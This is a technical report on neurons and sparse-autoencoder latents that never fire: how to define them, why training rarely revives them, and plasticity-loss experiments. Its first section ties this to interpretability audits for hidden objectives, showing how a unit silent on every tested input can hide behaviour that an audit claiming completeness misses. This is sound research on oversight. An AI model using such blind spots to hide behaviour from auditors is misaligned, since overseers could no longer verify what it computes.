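# What never-firing units imply for the completeness of interpretability audits

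## Never-firing units and what an audit claims to have covered

In many trained neural networks, some neurons output zero on every input that anyone has tried. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to read what a network represents, may also have dictionary entries that never respond to any input. Interpretability audits examine a model's internals to establish what it computes or whether it has hidden behaviour, so an auditor has to decide what to say about the units that never fired.

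### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as gᵢ = Wᵢh + bᵢ, where h is the list of outputs from the previous layer, and Wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias of neuron i. An activation function then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(g) = max(0, g), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron fires when its pre-activation is above zero. For instance, a neuron with weights 1 and 2 and a bias of −4 fires on the inputs (3, 1), where its pre-activation is 1, and outputs zero on (1, 1), where its pre-activation is −1.

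The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the network's error changes as that weight changes. Each training step uses these gradients to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. When a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is negative, a tiny change to its incoming weights doesn't change its output, so the gradient for those weights is zero on that input.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, these neurons sit in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the formula for such a block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, σ is the activation function, and each column of W₂ holds the weights that carry one neuron's output to the rest of the model. The original transformer used ReLU for σ. Many later models use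 smoother functions that seldom return an exact zero, so for those it makes more sense to count low activations than zeros.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a neuron in a language model seems rarely to stand for one recognisable thing. This makes an auditor's work harder. They instead work with features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and treat each one as a direction in a layer's activation space. The activation on a given input is then a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these to represent more features than there are dimensions, which is called superposition. In one of their small trained networks, five features had to fit into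 two dimensions. When most features were present on most inputs, the network represented only the two most important. When features were rare, it represented extra ones by using directions that were not all perpendicular.

Overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up some of its neighbours. How much this affects recovery of a feature depends on the readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two rare features share a single dimension, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while a linear one leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. That large language models use superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons.

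A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover such directions. It is a separate, small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. Given an activation h of n numbers, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, produces m numbers, nearly all of them zero, where m is usually several times n. The decoder, on the second, rebuilds the activation as a sum of the columns of W_dec, each scaled by its entry in z, plus a constant. Those columns are the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (2024) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use the same equations. This report follows *Gemma Scope* in calling a dictionary entry a "latent", a term that paper uses to distinguish the directions an SAE has learned from the features that the model supposedly has.

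In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second term penalises total latent activity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

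### What "dead" can mean

The literature often uses "dead" for three different conditions: a unit that never fired in a sample, a unit that cannot fire at all, and a unit that is merely much quieter than its neighbours. (A unit may be a neuron or a latent.)

A never-firing unit outputs zero on every input in a stated sample, and the size of that sample varies widely between papers. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024), the sample is a single batch of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), and neurons silent over a whole batch could turn back on later in training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activation. The criterion in *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) is silence over the entire training set, with "dead" reserved for neurons that stay silent as training continues.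 For dictionaries, Barez and colleagues also count latents that fire extremely rarely, and suggest a rate below 0.01 per cent as a possible cut-off. A latent that fired 900 times in 10 million tokens would be dead by that cut-off but not by the 10-million-token rule.

A provably dead unit cannot fire on any possible input to the network. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) uses "dead neuron" in this strict sense, over the network's whole input domain. The proof comes from the weights, not from a sample of inputs. For example, if a neuron has two inputs that always lie between 0 and 1, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of −3, its pre-activation can never exceed −1. Serra and colleagues automate this reasoning for whole networks by using an optimisation program to search for the largest pre-activation a neuron can reach over the domain. A negative upper bound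 proves that the neuron is "stably inactive", while a single input that gives a positive pre-activation proves that it is not. The result holds only for the domain tested, and the neuron in the example would fire if one of its inputs were 5.

Dormancy is a matter of degree. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron a score, its average absolute activation divided by the mean of that average across its layer:

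sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)|]

Here H is the number of neurons in the layer and E is an average over inputs. A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. With τ = 0, the definition covers only neurons with no activity on the inputs in question. With τ = 0.1, the usual setting in their experiments on revival, it also includes some neurons that fire. Suppose a neuron outputs 20 on one input in a thousand and zero on the others, in a layer where the average activation is 1. Its score is 0.02, so it is dormant at τ = 0.1, even though it is twenty times as active as the average neuron on that one input.

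A provably dead unit is silent on every sample from its domain, and a unit that is silent on a sample scores zero there, so it counts as dormant at any threshold. But a dormant unit is not necessarily silent on the sample, nor is a silent unit necessarily provably dead. A published percentage of "dead" units is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the criterion and sample used.

### Three claims of completeness

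Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes alignment audits as systematic investigations into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadens the definition to include any hidden or unintended behaviour, and sorts the auditor's tools into three categories. Black-box tools work through prompts and outputs, and scaffolded black-box tools add a second model that writes many varied prompts. White-box tools, such as SAEs, read or alter the model's internals, and an interpretability audit depends on them.

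One reason to examine a model's internals is that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Barez and colleagues therefore list verified absence, and guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs, among the purposes that most need an understanding of mechanism. Both require some kind of completeness, by which an auditor might mean any of three things.

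An audit may claim to have examined every unit. Elhage and colleagues explain that a "universal quantifier" over the fundamental units of a network's computation would be a large step towards showing that certain circuits do not exist. A list of neurons could serve as a list of features only if there were no superposition. With superposition, the claim to have examined every unit depends heavily on which units the auditor means. A list of units also doesn't fully explain what they do together.

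The other two claims concern explanation. An auditor may claim to explain the model's computation on a stated set of inputs, or on all possible inputs. A definition by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes the relation between these exact. They start from a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly does the work, and fix every other component at a constant value. The circuit is faithful over a set of inputs Z, with tolerance δ, if

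‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f_G is the full network and f_C the circuit. If Z is a finite list, the auditor can check the condition by running both on each item. If Z is the whole input domain, only a proof will do. Hadad and colleagues prove the condition for cases in between, continuous neighbourhoods around chosen images, in standard vision models from the verification literature. Circuits that came from sampling alone lost their faithfulness under even minute perturbations of the inputs.

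Matching outputs is a modest standard for an explanation. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The price of knowing how a network computes* that recordings of internal activity may not reveal which way is in use. They studied networks of four noisy binary units and measured integrated information, a quantity meant to capture how far a system works as a whole. With one unit unrecorded, mechanisms that differed by up to 1.13 bits on this measure produced identical data, out of a maximum of 1.21 bits for a four-unit system. Leaving out a single unit can therefore leave the measure almost entirely undetermined. But the units in that experiment were active. If a neuron never fires on a stated set of inputs, leaving it out does not weaken an explanation of what the model outputs on those inputs.

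### Deleting a silent neuron

Suppose neuron i outputs zero on every input in a set S. Its output hᵢ affects neuron j in the next layer only through the term wⱼᵢhᵢ in j's pre-activation, which is zero on S. Removing neuron i therefore leaves the next layer's pre-activations and outputs unchanged on S, and so leaves every later layer and the model's output unchanged too. The same holds for removing any number of silent neurons at once, since each contributes zero. The argument requires only that a neuron's output affect the rest of the model through its outgoing weights alone, as in the MLP formula above, where a silent neuron multiplies its column of W₂ by zero.

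An account can therefore be complete for S without mentioning these neurons. Serra and colleagues call two networks locally equivalent when they agree on every input in a stated domain, even if they differ elsewhere, and use this idea to shrink networks without changing their outputs on that domain. Their domain was every possible image with pixel values between 0 and 1. In digit-recognition networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained under a strong penalty on large weights, their program removed on average about 37 neurons from the first layer and 25 from the second. Some of these were silent, and others were always-on neurons that the program could merge. It found nothing to remove in networks trained without the penalty.

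Deleting a neuron because it never fired on a sample assumes that it would not fire on any other input. If it does fire on one, the error passed to the next layer is the neuron's output times its outgoing weight. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) documents the opposite mistake, in which neurons are assumed to be always on. Treating such neurons as linear is exact if they are proven never to switch off, but doing so without proof was the main failure in one of the paper's tasks.

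A network with two neurons is enough to see the difference:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 10)

An auditor tests it on inputs from 0 to 8. Over that range the pre-activation of the right-hand neuron runs from −10 to −2, so the neuron never fires, and the account "f(x) = x" is exact at every point and complete as a claim about those inputs. But at x = 12 the right-hand neuron outputs 2, which its outgoing weight scales to 10, so f(12) is 22 where the account predicts 12. More tests between 0 and 8 would never reveal this. An auditor who had recorded both neurons on every test input could still truthfully say that the audit had examined every unit.

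Now put an earlier layer in front, which computes x = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 9) from a raw input u. Whatever u is, x stays between 0 and 9. The right-hand neuron's pre-activation can no longer rise above −1, so the neuron is provably dead and "f(x) = x" holds for every input. (The lower limit matters as well, because f outputs zero for any negative x.)

The test record for f is the same in both cases, including the neuron's silence. The cases differ in the range of x, which the auditor can work out from the earlier layer's weights. The auditor can also use the silent neuron's own weights to find its threshold, which is 10, and how steeply the output would climb beyond it. An auditor who skipped the neuron because it never fired would miss both the threshold and the slope.

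### Silence in the model and silence in the instrument

Anthropic describes the features that an SAE finds as "virtual neurons", which work much like neurons but are easier to interpret. The comparison helps with interpreting features but is misleading when counting them. A neuron is part of the model, so it will change the output if the right input arrives, whether or not anyone has audited it. A latent belongs to the SAE, which is the auditor's tool. When a latent is zero on every activation in a sample, the deletion argument shows that dropping its column from the decoder leaves the reconstruction ĥ unchanged on that sample. The model itself is the same on every input with or without the latent, because it doesn't use the SAE, except in experiments that feed ĥ back into the model in place of h, as some evaluations of SAEs do.

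When a neuron never fires, the question is thus what input would activate it and whether the model could ever receive that input. For a latent that never fires, we need to know whether the wasted dictionary entry could have captured something that is now in the reconstruction error. Getting every latent to fire would not show that the audit is complete, because some error may remain and because, as Shi and colleagues note, a network does not necessarily use a feature even when people can describe it well in words.

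The two kinds of silence can also interact. Suppose researchers train an SAE on an MLP layer's activations, using text on which one neuron never fires. That neuron's coordinate is zero in every training example, so the training objective doesn't reward a dictionary direction that includes it. If the neuron later fires on some unusual input, its output will probably end up in the reconstruction error, where an auditor who reads only the latents would not see it.

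## How units in a network stop firing and why training rarely restarts them

Gradient descent cannot restart a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training input, because the gradient for each of its weights is zero. The neuron will fire again only if something else changes, such as the inputs it receives from earlier layers.

### Why a silent neuron gets no gradient

Write a neuron's pre-activation as g = w·h + b and its output as a = ReLU(g). The rest of the network turns a into a prediction, and the loss L measures how wrong the prediction is. A change in one weight wₖ can affect L only by changing g, which changes a, which changes L. The chain rule multiplies the rates of change along that path:

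∂L/∂wₖ = (∂L/∂a) · ReLU′(g) · hₖ

Here ∂L/∂a is how fast the loss changes with the neuron's output, and hₖ is the input that wₖ multiplies. ReLU′(g) is the slope of the activation function, which is 1 when g is positive and 0 when g is negative. So a negative pre-activation g makes the product zero, even if the loss would fall steeply with a larger output. The gradient for the bias is the same product without hₖ, so it is zero too.

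Each training step averages these gradients over a batch of inputs. If g is negative on every training input, every term in every average is zero, and plain gradient descent leaves the neuron's weights unchanged. The neuron in the earlier example has weights 1 and 2 and a bias of −4. If the training set consists of the inputs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1), its pre-activations are −1, −2 and −2, so training on these inputs will never change its weights.

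The outgoing weights stop changing as well. The gradient for each weight that carries a to the next layer is proportional to a, which is zero. These weights keep the values they had when the neuron last fired, or their random starting values if it never did. No gradient passes back through the neuron to earlier layers either, because it would be multiplied by ReLU′(g), which is also zero. Earlier layers may still change for other reasons, but the loss gradient does not steer them toward reactivating this neuron.

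Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, state the result as a theorem about whole networks. Let F be a set of units, and suppose that each unit v in F is saturated, meaning that its activation function has zero slope, on all the inputs encountered. Then the gradients for all the weights into F vanish on any batch. Write θ for the network's full list of parameters and θ_in(v) for those that feed unit v. Gradient descent can then move θ only within the set

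M_F = {θ : θ_in(v) = constant for every v in F}.

The proof idea combines the chain-rule argument above with the fact that M_F is flat. Zero gradients mean that an update has no component in any direction that leads out of M_F. Because M_F is flat, a step of any size then stays inside it. If M_F were curved, a step of finite length along a tangent would end up outside it.

The theorem assumes saturation but does not show that it will last. It keeps only the incoming weights fixed, and a pre-activation also depends on the inputs, which can change.

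### What can make it fire again

A silent unit can restart if training changes the earlier layers. In the example, if the input that used to arrive as (1, 1) now arrives as (1.5, 1.5), the pre-activation rises from −1 to 0.5, so the neuron fires with its old weights and receives gradients again. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* reports that 12.5 per cent of the units in the last layer of a small language model were silent on the first training batch, and nearly all of them later became active. In the first layer, 3 per cent were silent at the start, and almost none of those became active. Wild and Anderson, who ran the experiment, suggest that units in later layers may restart more easily because more of the network that feeds into them is changing.

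New data can also restart a neuron if it includes an input that exceeds the neuron's threshold. Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step regardless of the gradient, can do so only in some cases. If it shrinks the weights and the bias by the same factor, the pre-activation keeps its sign and the neuron stays silent. If it leaves a positive bias unchanged, the weights will eventually become too small to keep the pre-activation below zero.

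The noise in ordinary training doesn't move a silent neuron's weights, because it comes from the random choice of batch, and every batch gives a silent neuron a gradient of zero. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested this in *Maxwell's Demon at Work* by training small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Batch noise alone silenced about as many neurons as ordinary training did. Gaussian noise, which moves the weights of both silent and active neurons, silenced far fewer.

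Researchers have compared this process to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper who lets molecules through in only one direction. A neuron's weights keep changing while it is active but stop once it falls silent, so neurons mostly go from active to silent and seldom back. In an image classifier the researchers trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, the number of inactive neurons jumped early in training and few recovered later.

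Joudaki and colleagues also found that noise and dropout (randomly zeroing activations during training) could free units trapped as clones of one another, but they did not test this on silent units. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even for near-clones, small-batch training can stay stuck for an exponentially long time where an idealised model of training predicts escape.

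### Inputs far from zero

Each input h to a neuron's layer can be treated as a point in space. The neuron fires only for points on one side of a boundary, the flat surface where w·h + b = 0, so it is silent on a whole dataset when every input lies on the other side. If the inputs form a cloud scattered around zero, a randomly placed boundary will usually cut through it, and the neuron will fire on some inputs. If the cloud is tight and far from zero, most boundaries miss it, and the neuron fires on either every input or none.

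Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, measures this with a ratio called the offset:

γ = ‖μ‖ / √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

The numerator is the distance from zero to the mean input μ. The denominator is the spread of the inputs, which is the square root of the summed variances of the n inputs. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) had already used the same ratio, under the name outlier severity, in a formula for the share of latents that are silent when training begins.

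Their explanation splits the pre-activation into two parts. With the bias at zero, as it usually is at the start,

w·h = w·μ + w·(h − μ).

The term w·μ is the same for every input, while w·(h − μ) varies. When the offset is large, the constant term determines whether the neuron fires. Suppose one component of h is always close to 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large component adds 10 to the pre-activation, so the neuron fires on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so it never fires. Random starting weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so at a very large offset about half of the neurons start out firing on every input and the other half never fire.

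A bias of −w·μ would cancel the constant term, but a silent neuron's bias gets no gradient, so training can't move it to that value. Subtracting μ from the inputs also cancels the term and doesn't require any learning.

### Large steps and downward drift

A neuron that fires at the start of training can stop firing if one update moves its pre-activation too far. Under Adam, a single step changes each weight by at most about the learning rate η. The pre-activation changes by the sum of Δwₖhₖ over the neuron's n inputs. For inputs of size 1, that sum is about ηn if every weight change pushes in the same direction, but only about η√n if the directions are random, because most of the changes cancel.

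The difference is large for a wide layer. With a learning rate of 0.00025 and 3,136 inputs, as in Norton's main experiments, one step could move the pre-activation by 0.78 if the changes line up, but by only 0.014 if they don't. For a neuron with 64 inputs, one step could move it by at most 0.016.

There is good reason to expect some alignment between a neuron's weight updates and its inputs. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) writes the gradient for a single neuron's weights as an average of its input vectors, each multiplied by an error signal, and uses this form to analyse how updates line up with inputs. When the inputs share a large mean, the average is likely to point along that mean, and one step then moves the pre-activation in the same direction on every input. The degree of alignment has to be measured. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized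 Transformers* (2026) assumes partial alignment, in which case the learning rate has to fall as the ¾ power of the network's width, and reports that this agrees with its measurements.

*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a downward push on pre-activations early in training. At that stage, the network's output can be written as f = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(pⱼ), where pⱼ is the pre-activation of neuron j and vⱼ is that neuron's effect on the output. With a squared-error loss and a target y, the gradient for a positive pre-activation pᵢ is vᵢ·(f − y). Because the starting weights are random with a mean of zero, vᵢ·y averages to zero. But vᵢ·f includes ‖vᵢ‖²pᵢ, which is positive, and its other terms average to zero or more. The expected gradient is therefore positive, so gradient descent lowers pᵢ. This happens because an untrained network's output is noise, and shrinking that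 noise reduces the error.

The drift appeared even in networks trained on random data. In most of the networks tested, between 60 and 80 per cent of pre-activations were negative, and in one small GPT model nearly 90 per cent of activations were zero. These figures are shares of zeros across all inputs, not the number of units that never fire. If each input switched on a different tenth of a layer's units, 90 per cent of the layer's activations would be zero, but every unit would fire on some input.

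### Norton's experiments with frozen encoders

Norton tested the effects of offset and step size mainly in agents that learn Atari games by trial and error. Three convolutional layers, the encoder, turn each screen into 3,136 numbers, which feed a layer of 64 ReLU units. The encoder normally learns along with the rest of the network, but in most of these agents it kept its random starting weights, so training could not restart a unit by changing the layers that feed it. Training a sparse autoencoder cannot do this either, because the model whose activations it reads stays fixed.

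Under the main counting rule, a unit is live if its pre-activation is positive on at least 1 per cent of a saved set of screens. All other units count as dead, so the dead count can include units that fire occasionally.

Pong has a bright background that hardly changes, so its screens form a tight cloud far from zero. A random encoder leaves this offset mostly intact because its random filters treat the average screen and departures from it alike. Across 24 random encoders, the median offset of the output was 27.5 in Pong, 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. The activations that Norton used from the language model GPT-2 had an offset of 0.9.

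Six Pong agents, each with a different random encoder, finished 50 million steps with only 3 to 6 of their 64 units live. Norton then subtracted the average screen from every screen and trained agents with the same six encoders. The offset fell below 0.8, and 59 to 63 units were live at the end. Random starting weights would silence no more than about half the units on average, so many of those lost on the unaltered screens had probably fired at first. Norton could not establish how many were already silent before training and how many stopped firing during it.

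Subtracting the average also changes the encoder's input. As a check, Norton left the screens unchanged and added a fixed vector to the encoder's output. When this lowered the offset, 56 to 63 units were live at the end. When it raised the offset, only 2 or 3 were.

The table shows the range for each game across the six encoders in Norton's comparison of frozen and trained encoders. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

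| Encoder and screens | Pong: live units | Pong: million steps to reach 18 | Breakout: live units | Breakout: average training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, unaltered | 3–6 | not reached in 50 | 9–26 | 15–27 |
| Frozen, average subtracted | 59–63 | 3.3–4.6 | 30–37 | 21–24 |
| Trained, unaltered | 63–64 | 2.8–4.6 | 43–55 | 219–241 |
| Trained, average subtracted | 64 | 1.7–2.3 | 42–53 | 226–254 |

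In Pong, the subtraction let agents with a frozen encoder learn about as fast as agents with a trained encoder did on unaltered screens. Even on unaltered screens, a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs recovered the positions of the ball and paddles with an R² of at least 0.83, so the slow agents already had this information. This fits the view that the problem was in the layer after the encoder.

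The subtraction helped less in Breakout. It kept more units live, but it changed average scores by less than they can vary between repeated runs of the same agent, and the trained encoder stayed about 200 points ahead. Centred agents did reach a first score of 10 three to five times sooner. On screens from random play, the subtraction left an offset of 2.9 to 4.2 in Breakout, compared with less than 0.8 in Pong, and Norton did not test whether removing the rest would help. Raising the offset cut the median number of live units, counted by a rule based on average output, from 16 to 2 or fewer, and the scores collapsed.

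In the agents with a trained encoder, some units began firing again. On unaltered Pong screens, the number of live units fell to between 16 and 23 within about half a million steps and later rose to 63 or 64. Early in the same runs, the encoder's offset dropped from between 24 and 34 to below 2. This is consistent with changes in the encoder moving the inputs back across the units' boundaries, but Norton did not test whether those changes revived the units.

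The evidence on step size is weaker. In Breakout agents with frozen encoders, the layer with 3,136 inputs per unit lost a median of 75 per cent of its units, and the next layer, with 64 inputs per unit, lost 27 per cent. Shvetsov and colleagues' analysis also predicts this order, because earlier ReLU layers in their networks drifted further towards negative weights. In a more direct test on small image classifiers, Norton had to lower the learning rate roughly in proportion to the number of inputs to keep the same number of units live, as the step-size argument predicts if the weight changes align.

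#### What the number of live units measures

Agents with few live units could still play well. In an earlier study, Norton's *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), five Pong agents trained without random repeats of their actions all ended with scores between 16 and 20. Norton later reported that these five had kept only 3 to 8 live units. Three Breakout agents with 20 to 23 live units scored between 221 and 351, while an agent with a trained encoder scored 388. However, the five Pong agents needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as one with a trained encoder to reach an average score of zero. Five other Pong agents in the earlier study ended with only 1 or 2 live units and scores below zero, but they were trained with different software and with random repeats, so the low count may not be the reason. When Norton silenced the active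 units in Pong agents, the score fell to −21, so the agents did depend on those few units.

More live units did not guarantee better learning either. Dividing the learning rate of the first trained layer by 49 raised the live count in Breakout to between 36 and 46, but those agents scored lower than every agent at the usual rate, possibly because the smaller rate slowed their learning. In the image classifiers, raising the offset cut the median live count from 58 to 19 of 64, while accuracy rose from 0.928 to 0.964.

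The earlier study concluded that more complex games leave more units live, because it found 1 to 11 live units in Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. Norton now withdraws that conclusion. The same game with the same encoders can end with 3 live units or 63, depending on the offset, so the order of the games is not evidence about their complexity. In image classifiers, the task does affect the number of live units, but the direction of the effect differed between two output layers. With a standard output layer, harder tasks left fewer units live. With the other output layer, going from two classes to 32 raised the median number of live units from 10 to 50, as the earlier claim would predict.

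Norton reports several limits. The networks are small, the study covers only three games, and most settings have one run per encoder. Three runs of the same Breakout encoder differed by up to 7 live units. Several tests with criteria fixed in advance failed. One required a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower between offset and live units in Breakout, but the result was −0.75. For the Pong agents with and without the average screen, the study did not check that the units it counted as live were the ones the agents used, and that check failed in three other experiments.

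A more serious problem is that changing the offset in the agents and classifiers also changed the size of the layer's inputs. Larger inputs let each step move a pre-activation further, so some of the offset's apparent effect may come from step size. Norton held the overall size fixed only in sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2. Their share of silent latents rose from 0.2 per cent at the natural offset to 99.1 per cent at eight times that offset, and most of the latents that ended silent had been active at the start. Raising the offset at a fixed overall size also made the sparsity penalty stronger relative to the varying part of the inputs, but the share still rose overall when Norton corrected for that.

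### When units fall out of use in a transformer

In an ordinary transformer every layer keeps learning, so a unit that has stopped firing has more chances to start again. Wild and Anderson tracked unit firing over a million training steps in a six-layer language model with 32,768 ReLU units in each MLP block. Few units stopped firing in the first 8,000 steps. The number then rose sharply, especially in the first layer, and levelled off by about step 70,000. At the end of training, 13 per cent of the first layer's units fired anywhere in a batch, compared with 96 per cent in the last layer.

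To find out when the model could do without the silent units, they paused training at step 50,000 and listed every unit silent on the current batch, about 30 per cent of the total. They then forced those units to output zero for the rest of training. The model's accuracy was statistically no different from that of an unrestricted model, whereas performance collapsed when they did the same to a random 30 per cent of units. Silence on a single batch was therefore a good guide to which units the model could do without, even one-twentieth of the way through training. But the test does not show that the units would have stayed silent if left alone. It also measures average accuracy, which would barely change if a disabled unit mattered only on a few rare inputs.

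The silent units do not appear to have been spare capacity. Wild and Anderson tested this by training a second model in which each layer had only as many units as the corresponding layer of the first model had ended up using. If the silent units had been surplus, the second model should have used nearly all of its units, but similar proportions of its layers were silent. The first layer used 23 per cent of its units in the original model and 18 per cent in the smaller one, which also performed substantially worse.

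Few units stopped firing during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, which doesn't fit well with the idea that large weight updates knock units out by accident. A higher peak rate also didn't always silence more of the first layer. The share in use was 37 per cent at a peak of 0.001, 13 per cent at 0.003 and 20 per cent at 0.005. Wild and Anderson suspect that units stop firing because of the kinds of features each layer learns, but they did not test this directly.

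## What research on plasticity loss says about dormant units and their revival

A network that keeps training on changing data often gets worse at learning new things, which researchers call plasticity loss. Silent units are one suspected cause, so much of the evidence on whether such units restart comes from research on plasticity loss. Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

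### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

The dormancy score of Sokar and colleagues compares a neuron with the rest of its layer, so it can fall just because other neurons have become more active. Suppose a layer has four neurons with mean activations of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1. The layer average is 2, so the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and at a threshold of τ = 0.1 only the last neuron is dormant. If the first neuron's mean then grows to 40, the layer average rises to 11 and the third neuron's score falls to 0.08, so it counts as dormant too, although its own output hasn't changed.

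In 2023 they applied the score, with τ = 0, to DQN, an agent that plays Atari games by estimating the future reward of each possible action. The share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, possibly because DQN computes its training targets partly from its own estimates, so the targets move as the agent learns. To test this, they trained an image classifier on 10,000 pictures. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time the labels were shuffled, which happened every 20 passes through the data. Dormant neurons also built up in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but their number fell when the targets were fixed too. Moving targets therefore seem to contribute more to dormancy than changing inputs.

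Few dormant neurons appeared to restart. The researchers compared the neurons dormant at each point in training with those that had been dormant earlier, and the overlap grew as training went on. Deleting every neuron they found dormant didn't lower the agents' scores, but as with Wild and Anderson's experiment, this doesn't show that the neurons would have stayed dormant if left alone.

DQN normally makes one weight update for every four steps of play. Raising that rate made more neurons dormant, and scores fell. A lower learning rate helped somewhat. Making the layers two or four times as wide left the dormant percentage about the same. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, reduced dormancy only slightly. At τ = 0.1, however, a leaky neuron with only negative pre-activations can count as dormant while still receiving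 a small gradient, so that last result doesn't show that the neurons were stuck.

### Recycling dormant neurons

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, interrupts ordinary training every 1,000 steps to do the following:

1. Compute each neuron's dormancy score on a batch of 64 inputs.
2. Select the neurons that score τ or less.
3. Give each of them new random incoming weights, drawn from the distribution that supplied the original starting weights.
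4. Set their outgoing weights to zero.

With τ = 0, a neuron selected for reset outputs zero on the whole batch, so it contributes nothing to the next layer. After the reset it will probably fire on some of those inputs, but its outgoing weights are zero, so the network's output on the batch doesn't change. With a small positive τ, the neuron may have been contributing a little, and the reset removes that contribution. The output can also change on inputs outside the batch if the old neuron would have fired on them.

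The recycled neuron can now learn. Once it fires, its outgoing weights get a gradient, so the first update moves them away from zero. The incoming weights get no gradient on that step, because the neuron's output cannot affect the loss while its outgoing weights are all zero. From the second step on, both sets of weights can change. Sokar and colleagues also tried random outgoing weights, which lowered scores by disturbing the network's output.

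On a set of 17 Atari games, agents that used ReDo benefited from extra weight updates that made ordinary DQN collapse, and they outscored agents with weight decay or periodic resets of a whole layer. Recycling random neurons or the most active ones, instead of dormant ones, ruined performance. In simulated robot-control tasks, ReDo left scores roughly unchanged. With a half-width network on one of these tasks, the average score was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without it, but the reported spreads, 648 and 953, were larger than the difference.

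### Other ways to find inactive units

Dohare, Mahmood and Sutton had introduced a similar method, continual backpropagation, in 2021. It also resets little-used units, but it takes their outgoing weights into account when choosing them. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes the measure, called contribution utility, as a running average of

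|hᵢ| · Σₖ|wₖᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the unit's output and the wₖᵢ are its outgoing weights. Suppose that in a layer with an average activation of 1, one neuron averages 0.1 and has outgoing weights that total 50 in size, while another averages 2 and has outgoing weights that total 0.5. Their utilities are 5 and 1. ReDo at τ = 0.1 would reset the first neuron, but continual backpropagation would sooner reset the second, which has less effect on the next layer. When Sokar and colleagues ran both measures on the same reset schedule, however, the results were similar. They caution that the comparison was limited, partly because the original method updates its scores at every step.

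Neither measure works well for units stuck at a high output. The tanh function levels off near 1 and −1, so a tanh unit with a very large pre-activation outputs almost exactly 1 whatever the input. Its slope, 1 − h², is close to zero, so it hardly learns despite its high activation. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* therefore replaces |hᵢ| with 1 − hᵢ² in the utility, which makes such units candidates for a reset.

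*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes GraMa, a score with the same form as the dormancy score but with the average size of a neuron's gradient in place of its activation. The printed formula uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's output, which can be nonzero even when a ReLU neuron is silent. The paper's proof that a silent neuron scores zero instead uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's pre-activation, which is zero because ReLU's slope is zero there.

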